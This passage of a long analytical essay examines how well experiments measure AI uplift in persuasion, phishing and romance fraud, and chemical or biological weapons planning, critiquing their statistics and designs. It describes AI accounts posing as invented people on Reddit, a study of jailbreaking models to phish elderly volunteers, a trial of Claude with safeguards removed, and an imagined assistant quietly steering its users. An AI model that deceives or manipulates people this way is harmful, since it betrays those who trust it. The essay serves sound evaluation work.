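| Conspiracy theories | 2 months | nearly all |
| British political issues, 2026 experiments | 5–10 months | about 14% |
| Donation to Save the Children | about 4.5 months | none detectable |

The effect on conspiracy beliefs may have lasted because the chatbot answered the specific evidence each person had given, and few people later heard a rebuttal. By contrast, people constantly hear new arguments about political issues.

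In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The AI advantage had therefore shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. They argue that inattention or an attempt to please researchers can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. That is a good argument that the remaining 1.9 points were real persuasion, but it doesn't apply to the 11 points that disappeared, which could be any mix of persuasion that people forgot and participants trying to please researchers.

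Participants in these studies also hear from only one side. In 2010 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that opposing messages tended to cancel out when people received them together. When the messages arrived weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the first had faded. If both parties in an election used equally good chatbots, much of the effect measured in a one-sided experiment might disappear. But fraudsters and cult recruiters often try to isolate their targets from other voices, so a one-sided experiment is more realistic in those cases.

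### Hidden AI and the Reddit experiment

The evidence that people resist a persuader they know to be a machine is weak. In the quiz experiment, 91% of people who chatted with Claude recognized it as AI, and it still persuaded them more often than humans did. About half of those who chatted with a human wrongly thought their partner was AI, and they followed the advice about as often as those who guessed correctly. *Dialogues with Large Language Models Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs Even When the AI Is Perceived as Human* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that telling people they were talking with a human expert made little difference.

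An AI's persuasiveness may depend more on whether people catch it in an error than on its being a machine. Liu and colleagues found that Claude began about 13 points more persuasive than a human and lost about 1 point with each question. After people had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Human persuaders showed no such decline.

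Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion by secretly posting more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The AI accounts posed as people with relevant experiences, including a rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess the target's age, gender, politics and other traits from their posting history. A draft paper reported that the AI comments changed people's views three to six times as often as human comments did.

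Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and its rules required users to disclose AI-written content. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules. After the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, the university issued a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish.

The experiment had an important advantage over the paid studies, because nobody paid the targets or told them they were in a study. But its measurements were poor. The outcome was a "delta", a mark that users publicly award to a comment that changed their view, and they may award one for a well-made point without any lasting change of mind. The human comments came from whoever chose to reply, not from a randomly assigned control arm, and many of those people probably put in little effort. The AI accounts also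 used false identities, so their skill in arguing can't be separated from the effect of moving but invented life stories. And visitors to a forum called "change my view" are unusually willing to change their minds. The result is weak evidence that AI is several times more persuasive than people, but it does show that hidden AI accounts could operate on a popular forum for months before the public found out.

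### Campaigns and reach

Political scientists have much better field evidence on human persuasion. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as home visits, phone calls and mail, in American general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect on voters' choice of candidate was zero. They did find effects when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify persuadable voters. Contact long before the election also had an effect when measured immediately, but that effect faded before election day.

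AI might still persuade voters despite that finding. A two-way conversation is richer than a leaflet, and the chatbots in the British experiments outperformed experienced canvassers. But canvassers also move opinions by several points in a paid text chat, while campaign contact has almost no average effect in a general election. The tasks differ, since most of the chats were about policies rather than candidates. Even so, anyone who applies the AI results to elections without greatly reducing the estimated effects has to explain why AI would not show the same gap between study and election.

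Much of that gap comes from the difficulty of getting voters to talk to a chatbot. In a 2025 paper on the danger that persuasive chatbots pose to democracies, Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues tested chatbots on 10,417 people and then estimated the cost of getting voters to talk to one. They estimated that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with ordinary campaign methods. They also concluded that campaigns could expand the ordinary methods much more easily, because few voters seek out a political chatbot.

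An invented example shows how quickly a large effect can shrink. Suppose that a conversation moves opinions by 10 points, a campaign gets 2% of voters to have one, and 40% of the effect lasts until election day. The average shift across all voters is:

10 points × 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.08 points

| Voters reached | Immediate shift | Share that lasts | Shift across all voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 points | 40% | 0.08 points |
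| 2% | 15 points | 40% | 0.12 points |
| 2% | 10 points | 14% | 0.03 points |
| 20% | 10 points | 40% | 0.8 points |

Making the chatbot 50% more persuasive adds 0.04 points on the opinion scale, while reaching ten times as many people adds 0.72. These points are not shares of the vote. A small average shift could still matter if the campaign reached mostly undecided voters in a close race, or if the harm required only a few people to act, as in terrorist recruitment.

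### Assistants that people already trust

Experiments that use a single session with an unfamiliar chatbot may understate how much an everyday assistant could persuade people. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots each week, so an assistant's developer, or anyone who secretly gained control of it, would already have an audience. If an assistant used by half the population moved its users' opinions by only 2 points, and daily use kept the effect from fading, the population's average opinion would shift by 1 point, more than twelve times as much as in the campaign example.

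An assistant could also have far more information about its users than the systems in these experiments had. In the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal information increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. That information was the person's initial opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. After months of use, an assistant's data might show which arguments had worked on someone, whom they trusted and when they were about to make a decision. The small effect of personalization in the experiments is therefore weak evidence about how much it would help such an assistant persuade people.

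The persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. Trust might also change how people check claims. Someone who doubts a political advertisement may ask their assistant whether it is true, but if the assistant is the persuader, the same system supplies both the claim and the check. An assistant could also influence a decision without arguing, by leaving out an option or mentioning one product first. Opinion ratings before and after a debate would not detect this.

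Long use could also protect people, because an assistant that often misled its users would give them many chances to notice. The quiz takers trusted Claude less once they had caught it arguing for a wrong answer. But Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time in the quiz. An assistant that gave hundreds of useful answers for every misleading one would be much harder to catch, and its users would have more reason to forgive a mistake.

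## Tests of AI-assisted fraud

A fraudster gains nothing from changing a victim's opinion unless the victim then hands over money or account details. Most experiments on AI-assisted fraud study phishing, in which a criminal poses as someone trustworthy to get people to click a link or enter a password. Spear phishing is phishing with a message tailored to one person.

### Judging messages, voices and imaginary inboxes

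In the least realistic studies, people know they are looking at possible scams and lose nothing by being wrong. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared ratings of personalized AI-written emails with ratings of real phishing samples. Raters found the AI-written emails more realistic and less suspicious, and the more personalized these emails were, the less suspicion they aroused (a correlation of −0.49). But ordinary phishing is often mass mail, so the comparison mixes the effect of AI with that of personalization. Someone who has to rate how suspicious an email is will also look for faults that a busy person would miss.

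Experiments on cloned voices have a similar weakness. Listeners usually have to decide whether a recording is human or AI, and guessing would be right about half the time. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports accuracy between 60% and 80% in many studies. Barrington and colleagues (2025) cloned the voices of more than 200 speakers. Their listeners correctly judged whether a voice was AI only about 60% of the time, and they thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026).

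In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people who heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones. They often mistook AI voices for human, but some of their errors were the reverse, which does not help a scammer.

People might do better or worse on a real call. A parent who hears a child in distress probably isn't wondering whether the voice is synthetic. But the parent knows that voice far better than a volunteer knows a stranger's, and can hang up and call back. None of these accuracy figures measures how much more money a cloned voice would bring in than a human impersonator.

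Role-playing exercises, in which people handle imaginary emails, have also given misleading results. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) describes several that found training helps people recognize phishing. But Ho and colleagues found that such training lowered the failure rate at a large hospital system by only 1.7 percentage points. One likely reason is that laboratory participants have set aside time to learn, whereas more than half of the training sessions at the hospital ended within 10 seconds.

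### Volunteers who don't know it is a scam

In a more realistic design, volunteers agree to take part in a study but don't know that it simulates a fraud. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) used this design to study romance-baiting, in which criminals build a friendship or romance by text over weeks and then steer the victim into a fake investment. For seven days, 22 participants texted with each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day. They believed both partners were human, but one was an AI system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The request succeeded with 46% of participants when it came from the AI system and 18% when it came from a human. Participants also reported trusting the AI system more.

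Those shares amount to about 10 and 4 people. Chance alone would produce such a gap about 3% of the time if everyone who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI system's, and about 18% of the time if no one installed both. The apps also differed, with the human partners recommending a puzzle game and the AI system a productivity tool.

The control arm was weak too. The human partners were people from a university with six hours of training who did the texting as part of their regular jobs. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and, in many cases, the desperation of forced laborers. But one of the AI system's advantages might well carry over to real scams. Participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, apparently because it was so attentive, and a scammer handling dozens of victims would struggle to be as attentive.

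Phishing experiments don't require participants to keep talking to anyone. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people around universities, who expected to receive targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned participants to four groups of about 25 and recorded who clicked on a link.

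| Type of email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly edited | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI with human corrections | 56% |

AI had an uplift of 42 points over spam and none over the experts. The comparison with the experts is very imprecise, because the groups were so small that the true difference could be almost 30 points in either direction. The comparison with spam again doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of personalization, because the AI system researched each person and wrote to them individually, while the spam only mentioned a research seminar.

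Heiding and colleagues concluded that AI had caught up with human experts within a year. In their earlier experiment, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30% to 44% of people clicked on emails by GPT-4 and 69% to 79% clicked on emails that people had written using an expert method. The AI click rate then rose, but the experts' rate also fell by at least 15 points, so a good part of the gap closed because the experts' emails did worse. In the earlier experiment, 19% to 28% of people clicked on the spam emails used as a control. If the 2024 control group had clicked at that rate, the risk ratio for the AI emails would have been between 1.9 and 2.8 instead of 4.5. A 2026 journal article by Heiding and colleagues reports the same 101 people, so it isn't a new test with newer models.

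Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, worked with Reuters journalists to test 108 older volunteers, who knew only that they had joined a study about emails. Each received one to three AI-written messages. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, and about 4% of the 268 emails led to a click. Nobody received a human-written scam, so the test shows that AI-written phishing can fool older people but not whether AI makes phishing more effective.

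Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) used more realistic conditions, although without AI, in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*. They mailed and phoned 644 older people, posing as an invented government agency. These people had agreed to join a long-term study of aging, some of them many years earlier, but had not agreed to this experiment.

### Tests at work

Many employers send their staff simulated phishing as part of security training, which lets researchers observe people as they read their normal mail.

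In Ho and colleagues' data, the failure rate depended heavily on the lure, the story that a message tells to get a click. Over eight months in 2023, 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health received simulated phishing with ten different lures. Only 1.8% failed when the message was about an Outlook password, compared with 30.8% when it was about vacation policy. A study that gave the vacation message to its AI arm and the password message to its control arm would produce a risk ratio of 17 even if AI had written neither. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, used a published scale of how hard a phishing message is to recognize when they tested 12,511 employees of a financial technology firm. With such a scale, researchers could at least tell when a control arm had received a message that was unusually easy to recognize.

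The length of the test matters just as much. In the first month, 9.7% of the hospital employees clicked on a simulated phishing link, and by the eighth month, 56% had clicked on at least one. A one-month test would have missed most of the employees who eventually clicked.

Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, tested about 9,000 university workers with emails that seemed to come from inside the university. AI-written emails were about as effective overall as those written by communications professionals, but significantly more effective when the lure drew on current events.

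The most informative recent test is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026), a study of 7,741 employees of a German university. An AI system searched the web for each person's email address and wrote an email based on what it found. About 10.0% of recipients clicked, compared with 3.7% for a generic AI-written email and 4.1% for a generic human-written one. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization by AI nearly triples the click rate.

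However, the researchers could send personalized emails only to employees with information online, while most of the generic emails went to employees without any. They also sent generic emails to some employees with information online, which allows a fairer comparison between the two kinds of email.

| Information online | Personalized by AI | Generic, by AI | Generic, by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
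| A little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| A medium amount | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |

A simple average of the first three rows gives 10.4% for personalized emails, 6.8% for generic AI-written ones and 4.9% for generic human-written ones. The risk ratio for personalized emails is then about 1.5 relative to generic AI-written ones and 2.1 relative to generic human-written ones, rather than almost 3. These figures are rough because each generic rate in those rows comes from only about 100 people.

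Emails personalized by a human did much better than either. A senior researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 emails, and 24.2% of the recipients clicked. AI therefore had a negative uplift of 14 percentage points compared with a skilled person. That gap has probably narrowed since. Czybik and colleagues used small models that run on a single graphics processor, and ChatGPT wrote better profiles of the few consenting people they tried it on. All the experiments above that measured how people responded to AI-run scams used models from 2025 or earlier, so an attacker with a current model would probably do better than their AI arms did.

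### Who takes part and what they suspect

The volunteers in Heiding and colleagues' 2024 study all had ties to universities, and 28% worked or studied in technology and computer science. Some of the older volunteers in the 2025 test belonged to a computer club. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that romance scammers, by contrast, look early on for people who have money and seem lonely or trusting, and drop the rest. A group of volunteers includes many people a scammer would have dropped, so its average may understate the danger to the people scammers pursue.

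Consent may also put people on guard, as Heiding and Lermen suspect it did with their older volunteers. The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019), which tested 10,929 employees of a Dutch ministry without telling them about the experiment. About a third of the unprepared employees clicked a link, and the share was 7 points lower among those who had received three emails about phishing in the preceding weeks. Agreeing to a vague "study on emails" is a much weaker hint than those three emails, so its effect is probably smaller.

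Consent could even make people less suspicious. The volunteers in the 2024 experiment had told a university project what field they worked in and agreed to receive tailored emails. Many then received what looked like an invitation to work on research in that field. This probably helps explain why their click rate was 54%, compared with 10% for employees sent a personalized AI-written email in Czybik and colleagues' study.

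A warning, like missing stakes, distorts measured uplift only if it affects one arm more than the other. This may have happened in Czybik and colleagues' study. The university announced the phishing exercise a week ahead, and the generic human-written email closely resembled messages from earlier exercises. Employees therefore had practice at spotting the control arm's email but not the personalized ones, which would exaggerate AI's advantage.

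Ethics boards have allowed researchers to deceive people but not to cause them losses. Gressel and colleagues' board let them hide the AI system's identity because it judged the risks no greater than in everyday messaging. The researchers kept the chats platonic, watched for signs of distress and told participants the truth immediately afterward. Yu and colleagues' board did not require fresh consent for the fake government calls. The pandemic then disrupted the planned debriefing.

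Workplace tests tend to be more realistic partly because they involve less consent. Czybik and colleagues had no ethics board to consult, so they sought approval from the university's administration, privacy officers and elected staff council, and employees could not opt out. The review board at UC San Diego decided that Ho and colleagues' analysis was not human subjects research because the hospital had already collected and anonymized the data.

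### From contact to loss

Most of these experiments end with a click, a reply or a rating of trust. Yu and colleagues followed their targets through more stages. Of the 644 people, 203 answered the phone or called the number they had received, and 106 of those showed no skepticism. About 77 gave personal information, and roughly 30 gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. It is unknown whether any of them would have lost money.

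Estimates of what happens after a click vary widely. In the Dutch ministry, 22% of unprepared employees gave their password, which was about two-thirds of those who clicked. Bethany and colleagues cite research on real phishing sites in which at least 7.4% of visitors gave their login details and later suffered fraudulent transactions. The two figures describe different stages and different populations, but they show that a click rate alone is a poor measure of losses. Banks also stop some frauds. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked on one of Heiding and Lermen's emails had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the transaction.

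The invented example below shows the stages of a fraud from first contact to loss. In the second column, AI doubles the number of clicks, but most of the additional people who click become suspicious before they enter any details. In the third, AI lets the criminal contact ten times as many people, but the success rate at each stage stays the same.

| Stage | Without AI | AI doubles clicks | AI multiplies contacts by ten |
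|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Received the message | 9,000 | 9,000 | 90,000 |
| Clicked | 900 | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| Entered account details | 450 | 540 | 4,500 |
| Criminal attempted a payment | 90 | 108 | 900 |
| Lost money | 45 | 54 | 450 |
| Losses per 1,000 contacted | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 |

A phishing experiment that counted clicks per target would show a risk ratio of 2 in the second case, although losses rise by only 20%. It would show no uplift in the third case, where losses increase tenfold.

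### Cheaper fraud with the same success rate

AI can increase the number of attacks by making each one cheaper. Heiding and colleagues estimated this effect in their 2024 study with a simple model:

Expected profit per email = m × p × q − cost

Here m is the money from a successful fraud, p is the chance that the target clicks, and q is the chance that a click leads to money. They took p from their experiment and set m at $136, based on industry estimates. They found no credible figure for q, so they used the median rate at which clicks turn into revenue in legitimate online marketing, 2.35%. The table applies their figures to a criminal whose time is worth $5.47 an hour, the average wage in Russia.

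| | Human expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Expected revenue per email | $1.73 | $1.72 |
| Cost per email | $2.74 | $0.14 |
| Expected profit per email | −$1.01 | $1.58 |

The click rates are practically the same, but the expert loses money and the AI user makes a profit, which could attract more criminals.

But the calculation favors AI, because it counts half an hour of expert work for every recipient, whereas the experts in the experiment wrote one email and sent it to their whole group. Spread over 25 people, that half hour costs about 11 cents per email, and the expert's profit rises to $1.61 per email, slightly more than the AI user's. Heiding and colleagues expect that one general email would work badly on a larger and more varied group, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

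The borrowed value of q matters even more. After adding the cost of building the AI tool, Heiding and colleagues estimated that a criminal would have to target 2,859 people to break even if q were 7.9%, and 54,123 if it were 0.6%. The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

Czybik and colleagues' results suggest that AI-written emails can get fewer clicks per target than handwritten ones but more clicks per dollar. Each AI-written email cost about 3 cents, while a handwritten one would cost 64 cents for seven minutes of the researcher's time at the Russian wage. With $100, a criminal could send about 157 handwritten emails and get 38 clicks, or send 3,300 AI-written emails and get 330. AI's advantage would disappear if the criminal had only 100 suitable targets or wanted access to one particular person's account.

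Greater volume can also mean contacting the same people more often. If each message independently has a 10% chance of fooling a recipient, eight messages will fool 57% of recipients at least once (1 − 0.9⁸). An experiment that sends each person one email can't detect this kind of uplift.

Few studies measure cost, and none of the experiments above measured how many more attacks criminals would make with AI. In romance scams, the savings may be smaller than they appear. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them trafficking victims. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did scripted texting that AI could take over. All 34 insiders who were asked about AI said their operations used ChatGPT daily, but mostly to translate, polish and draft messages for human workers. Insiders said forced labor was still cheaper than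 an AI system that could run the conversations.

Senior specialists also take over when it is time to get the money, because managers don't want to risk losing weeks of work to a mistake. If AI produced ten times as many trusting victims but the specialists could handle only twice as many as they do now, losses would at most double unless the operation trained more specialists or let AI handle that stage too.

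## Weapons studies that grade written plans and answers

In most weapons studies, researchers ask volunteers to write a plan or answer technical questions, and then grade what they write. They rely on written work because nobody can stage a harmless mass-casualty attack the way fraud researchers can send people a harmless scam and count who falls for it.

### How a planning exercise works

A quiz measures what a model knows, but not whether that knowledge helps a person with a particular goal. Anthropic gives this as one of its reasons for running planning exercises.

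In a typical exercise, researchers give volunteers a scenario, such as a lone attacker with a small budget and a particular target. The volunteers then have a few hours to a few days to write a plan covering each stage, from getting materials to releasing the weapon. Experts score the plans against a rubric. In the better studies, the experts don't know which volunteers had AI help.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, review the early studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In 2024, RAND compared 15 small teams that planned a biological attack, and found no significant difference between plans written with and without AI models from the summer of 2023. That year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students,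 and found at most a mild uplift, which was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The models in both studies are far out of date.

### Anthropic's trials

In 2025, Anthropic asked contractors to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people and up to two days. The control group had only the internet, while the AI group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

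Gupta and colleagues report that plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control arm's, and plans written with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic adds in its system card, a public report on how it tested the model, that all participants made critical mistakes. It still considered Opus 4's result too close to its threshold to rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain such weapons. It released Opus 4 with stricter protections as a "precautionary and provisional action", a phrase quoted in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

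Anthropic's caution was reasonable, but 2.53 is a ratio of rubric scores, and it doesn't mean Opus 4 made an attack two and a half times as likely to succeed.

In 2026, Anthropic set a harder task for its trial of Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a virus. The rubric had 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic decided in advance to consider the result notable if the AI arm averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

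| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control arm of six people with only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. The biologists seem to have added little, since Mythos Preview did about as well alone.

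Groups using the newer Opus 4.6 averaged one more critical failure than groups using Opus 4.5. Anthropic notes that trial conditions differed, since the Opus 4.5 groups spread their 16 hours over four days and the later groups over three. If that change or chance can move the average by one failure, the gap of 1.3 between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview is not good evidence of how much the models themselves improved.

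*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that Anthropic already treats several models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training, so it now assesses whether they can replace or speed up expert researchers. In a system card from June 2026, Anthropic describes five three-person teams that planned catastrophic scenarios with Claude Mythos 5. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

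The same card describes an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist outscored all three teams with a specialist. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but if all six teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The exercise also had no group without AI, so it didn't measure how large the specialists' advantage would normally be.

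### Amazon's study of 527 non-experts

Gupta and colleagues ran a far larger planning exercise, with 527 participants and all four types of weapon. They invited more than 7,000 people and set limits on participants' prior training for each type. The biological exercise, for example, required at least one college course in a relevant subject but excluded anyone who had finished a degree in it.

Each participant received a scenario with a fixed weapon, target and budget, and about a page on the attacker's life, motives and path to extremism. They wrote their plans in the first person, as if they were that attacker. The researchers divided them into three groups:

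| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Internet search | Revised the same plan with the AI model |
| Control only | Internet search | Did not take part |
| AI only | AI model | Did not take part |

This design measures two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the difference between plans written from scratch with the model and plans written from scratch without it. Revisionist uplift is the improvement in the crossover group's plans from the first day to the second.

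At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security operations graded each plan, without knowing whether its author had used AI. They scored the accuracy and completeness of each stage on an 11-point scale and estimated the chances that the stage and the whole plan would succeed. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" if the gain on any measure was statistically significant and at least 10% of that measure's scale, for both new and revised plans.

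Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added training data and filters to address the problem, and reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

Requiring both statistical significance and a minimum effect size improves on most earlier studies. A rule based on significance alone could flag a trivial gain in a very large trial, and one based on size alone could flag a chance result in a very small trial. Setting the rule in advance also makes it harder for a company to explain away an unwelcome result.

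However, requiring a gain of 10% of the scale is a poor test when success is unlikely. The technical experts gave AI-assisted biological plans an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon and a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Neither figure could have been a gain of 10 percentage points, even if the plans written without AI had scored zero. AI could have raised the chance of delivery sevenfold, from 1% to 7%, without meeting the threshold on that measure. Other measures, such as accuracy, left room for a 10% gain.

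In the revisionist comparison, nobody spent the second day revising a plan without AI, so any improvement could have come from the model, from four more hours of work, or from seeing the plan with fresh eyes. A fourth group that revised its plans with internet search would have separated the model's effect from the other two. Requiring a generative gain as well gives some protection against a false alarm.

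### Studies that use question sets

Some researchers ask volunteers difficult technical questions, which have the advantage of known answers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, ran the largest such uplift study among the published ones that Gupta and colleagues list. They gave 57 biology novices tasks from eight question sets. Their paper, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, covers short questions and computer-based design problems, with time limits from 90 minutes to 13 hours. The AI group could use several leading models from 2025, and the control group used web search with AI features turned off.

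Accuracy was about 17% for novices with AI and about 5% for those without it, a risk ratio of about 3.4. The headline figure, "4.16 times as accurate", is an odds ratio. The gain is large, and the AI arm did better on seven of the eight sets.

The exception was a long virology task, on which the control arm scored 58% and the AI arm 53%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that giving everyone the key scientific paper removed most of the room for uplift. If so, much of the uplift on that task would have come from finding the right source, which a persistent person might also manage without AI.

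AI alone often scored higher than novices using it. On a set of molecular biology questions, for instance, AI alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. The novices may have rejected good advice or failed to ask for it. An attacker who simply copied the AI's answers might have done better than these novices, so the study could understate uplift on these questions.

Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert results. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes per task on most of the short-answer sets, so the comparison doesn't show that AI makes a novice as capable as an expert who has the same amount of time.

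Most of the question-set results also come from only ten people, who alternated between using AI and not using it. The other 47 did the long virology task or one of three coding tasks. Participants earned $28 or $50 an hour, with no reward for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that this gave the question-answering group little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to try hard.

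Scores at regular checkpoints hint at the effect of trying harder. The AI arm improved over time on most sets, while the control arm hardly improved. If extra effort works like extra time, real stakes would increase uplift on these tasks, the opposite of what payment did in Shaw and Nave's short reasoning puzzles. But participants could stop once they felt stuck, whereas an attacker might look for new sources.

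Question sets are also becoming less useful as a warning. Epoch AI found that AI systems had quickly passed human experts and approached perfect scores on most public biology sets. Once every new model beats the experts, a high score no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a harmless one.

### The Beam trial and its zeros

Question sets and planning exercises can give very different results for the same model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, Reflection AI's first public model, correctly answered 61% of questions about laboratory work with human pathogens. This was the best result among 13 models and about twice the score of a typical expert. Yet almost nobody in the company's planning exercise made any progress with Beam's help.

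Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. They could use no other source. An expert then graded each plan on 14 features.

| Model | Scored zero | Median score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 9 of 10 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 8 of 10 | 0 | 6.6 |

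One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI acknowledges that the trial was small and the difference was not statistically significant, but concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices.

The zeros give that conclusion some support. Neither model enabled most non-scientists to write a competent plan in an afternoon, and because scores could not go below zero, a control arm with only the internet could not have done worse than most of these participants.

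But ten people are too few to rule out an effect on a minority. If one novice in ten could write a dangerous plan with a model's help, a group of ten would include no such person 35% of the time. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from less than 1% to about 45%. The person who scored 56 may have been a fluke or may represent many others, and it's impossible to tell which from a median of zero. An attack needs only one capable person, so the highest scores matter more than the median.

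The trial also had no arm without AI. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 makes sense for testing whether Beam adds to the danger from models anyone can already download, but it can't show that either model gives no uplift over the internet. If Kimi K3 had helped a great deal, an equally helpful Beam would have looked harmless in this comparison.

Beam's low scores may partly reflect refusals. On a separate test, it refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. Reflection AI does not mention using a version of Beam without refusals in the planning exercise. This matters more for Beam than for a model that stays on a company's servers, because people can download Beam's weights and modify it to refuse less. The trial is therefore weak evidence that Beam is safer than Kimi K3, and it does not rule out uplift from either model.

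### Plans as surrogates for attacks

A graded plan is what medical researchers call a surrogate outcome, a convenient measurement that stands in for the one they care about. Surrogates can fail badly, as they did in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s. The trial tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because such heartbeats predict death. Patients who took the drugs died at a higher rate than patients who did not.

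In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions under which a surrogate can replace the real outcome in a trial. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the real outcome, and the surrogate must predict the real outcome. The hardest condition to meet is that the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect. For a planning exercise, it means:

P(success | plan score, AI) = P(success | plan score, no AI)

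For plan scores to measure AI uplift, two people whose plans have the same score must be equally likely to succeed, even if only one of them used AI. There are good reasons to doubt this. Someone who copied a plan from a chatbot may understand it less well than someone who worked it out alone, but an attacker with AI could keep asking it for help while carrying out the plan.

Suppose AI raises the share of people who write a good plan from 20% to 60%. Without AI, a good plan succeeds 10% of the time and a poor plan 1%. The table shows what could happen with AI.

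| Invented case | Success, control arm | Success, AI arm | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the plan matters | 2.8% | 6.4% | 2.3 |
| AI users understand their plans less well, so good ones succeed 4% of the time | 2.8% | 2.8% | 1 |
| AI also helps carry out the plan, so good ones succeed 20% of the time and poor ones 3% | 2.8% | 13.2% | 4.7 |

A planning exercise would give the same result in all three cases. It could also find no uplift when there was some. If AI didn't improve the plans but helped people carry them out as much as it does in the last row, the success rate would rise from 2.8% to 6.4% while the grades stayed the same.

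In Amazon's results, the quality of the model's instruction did not predict the quality of plans for chemical weapons. Experts judged the instruction to be expert-level or better in 69% of cases for chemical weapons and 68% for radiological weapons, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift.

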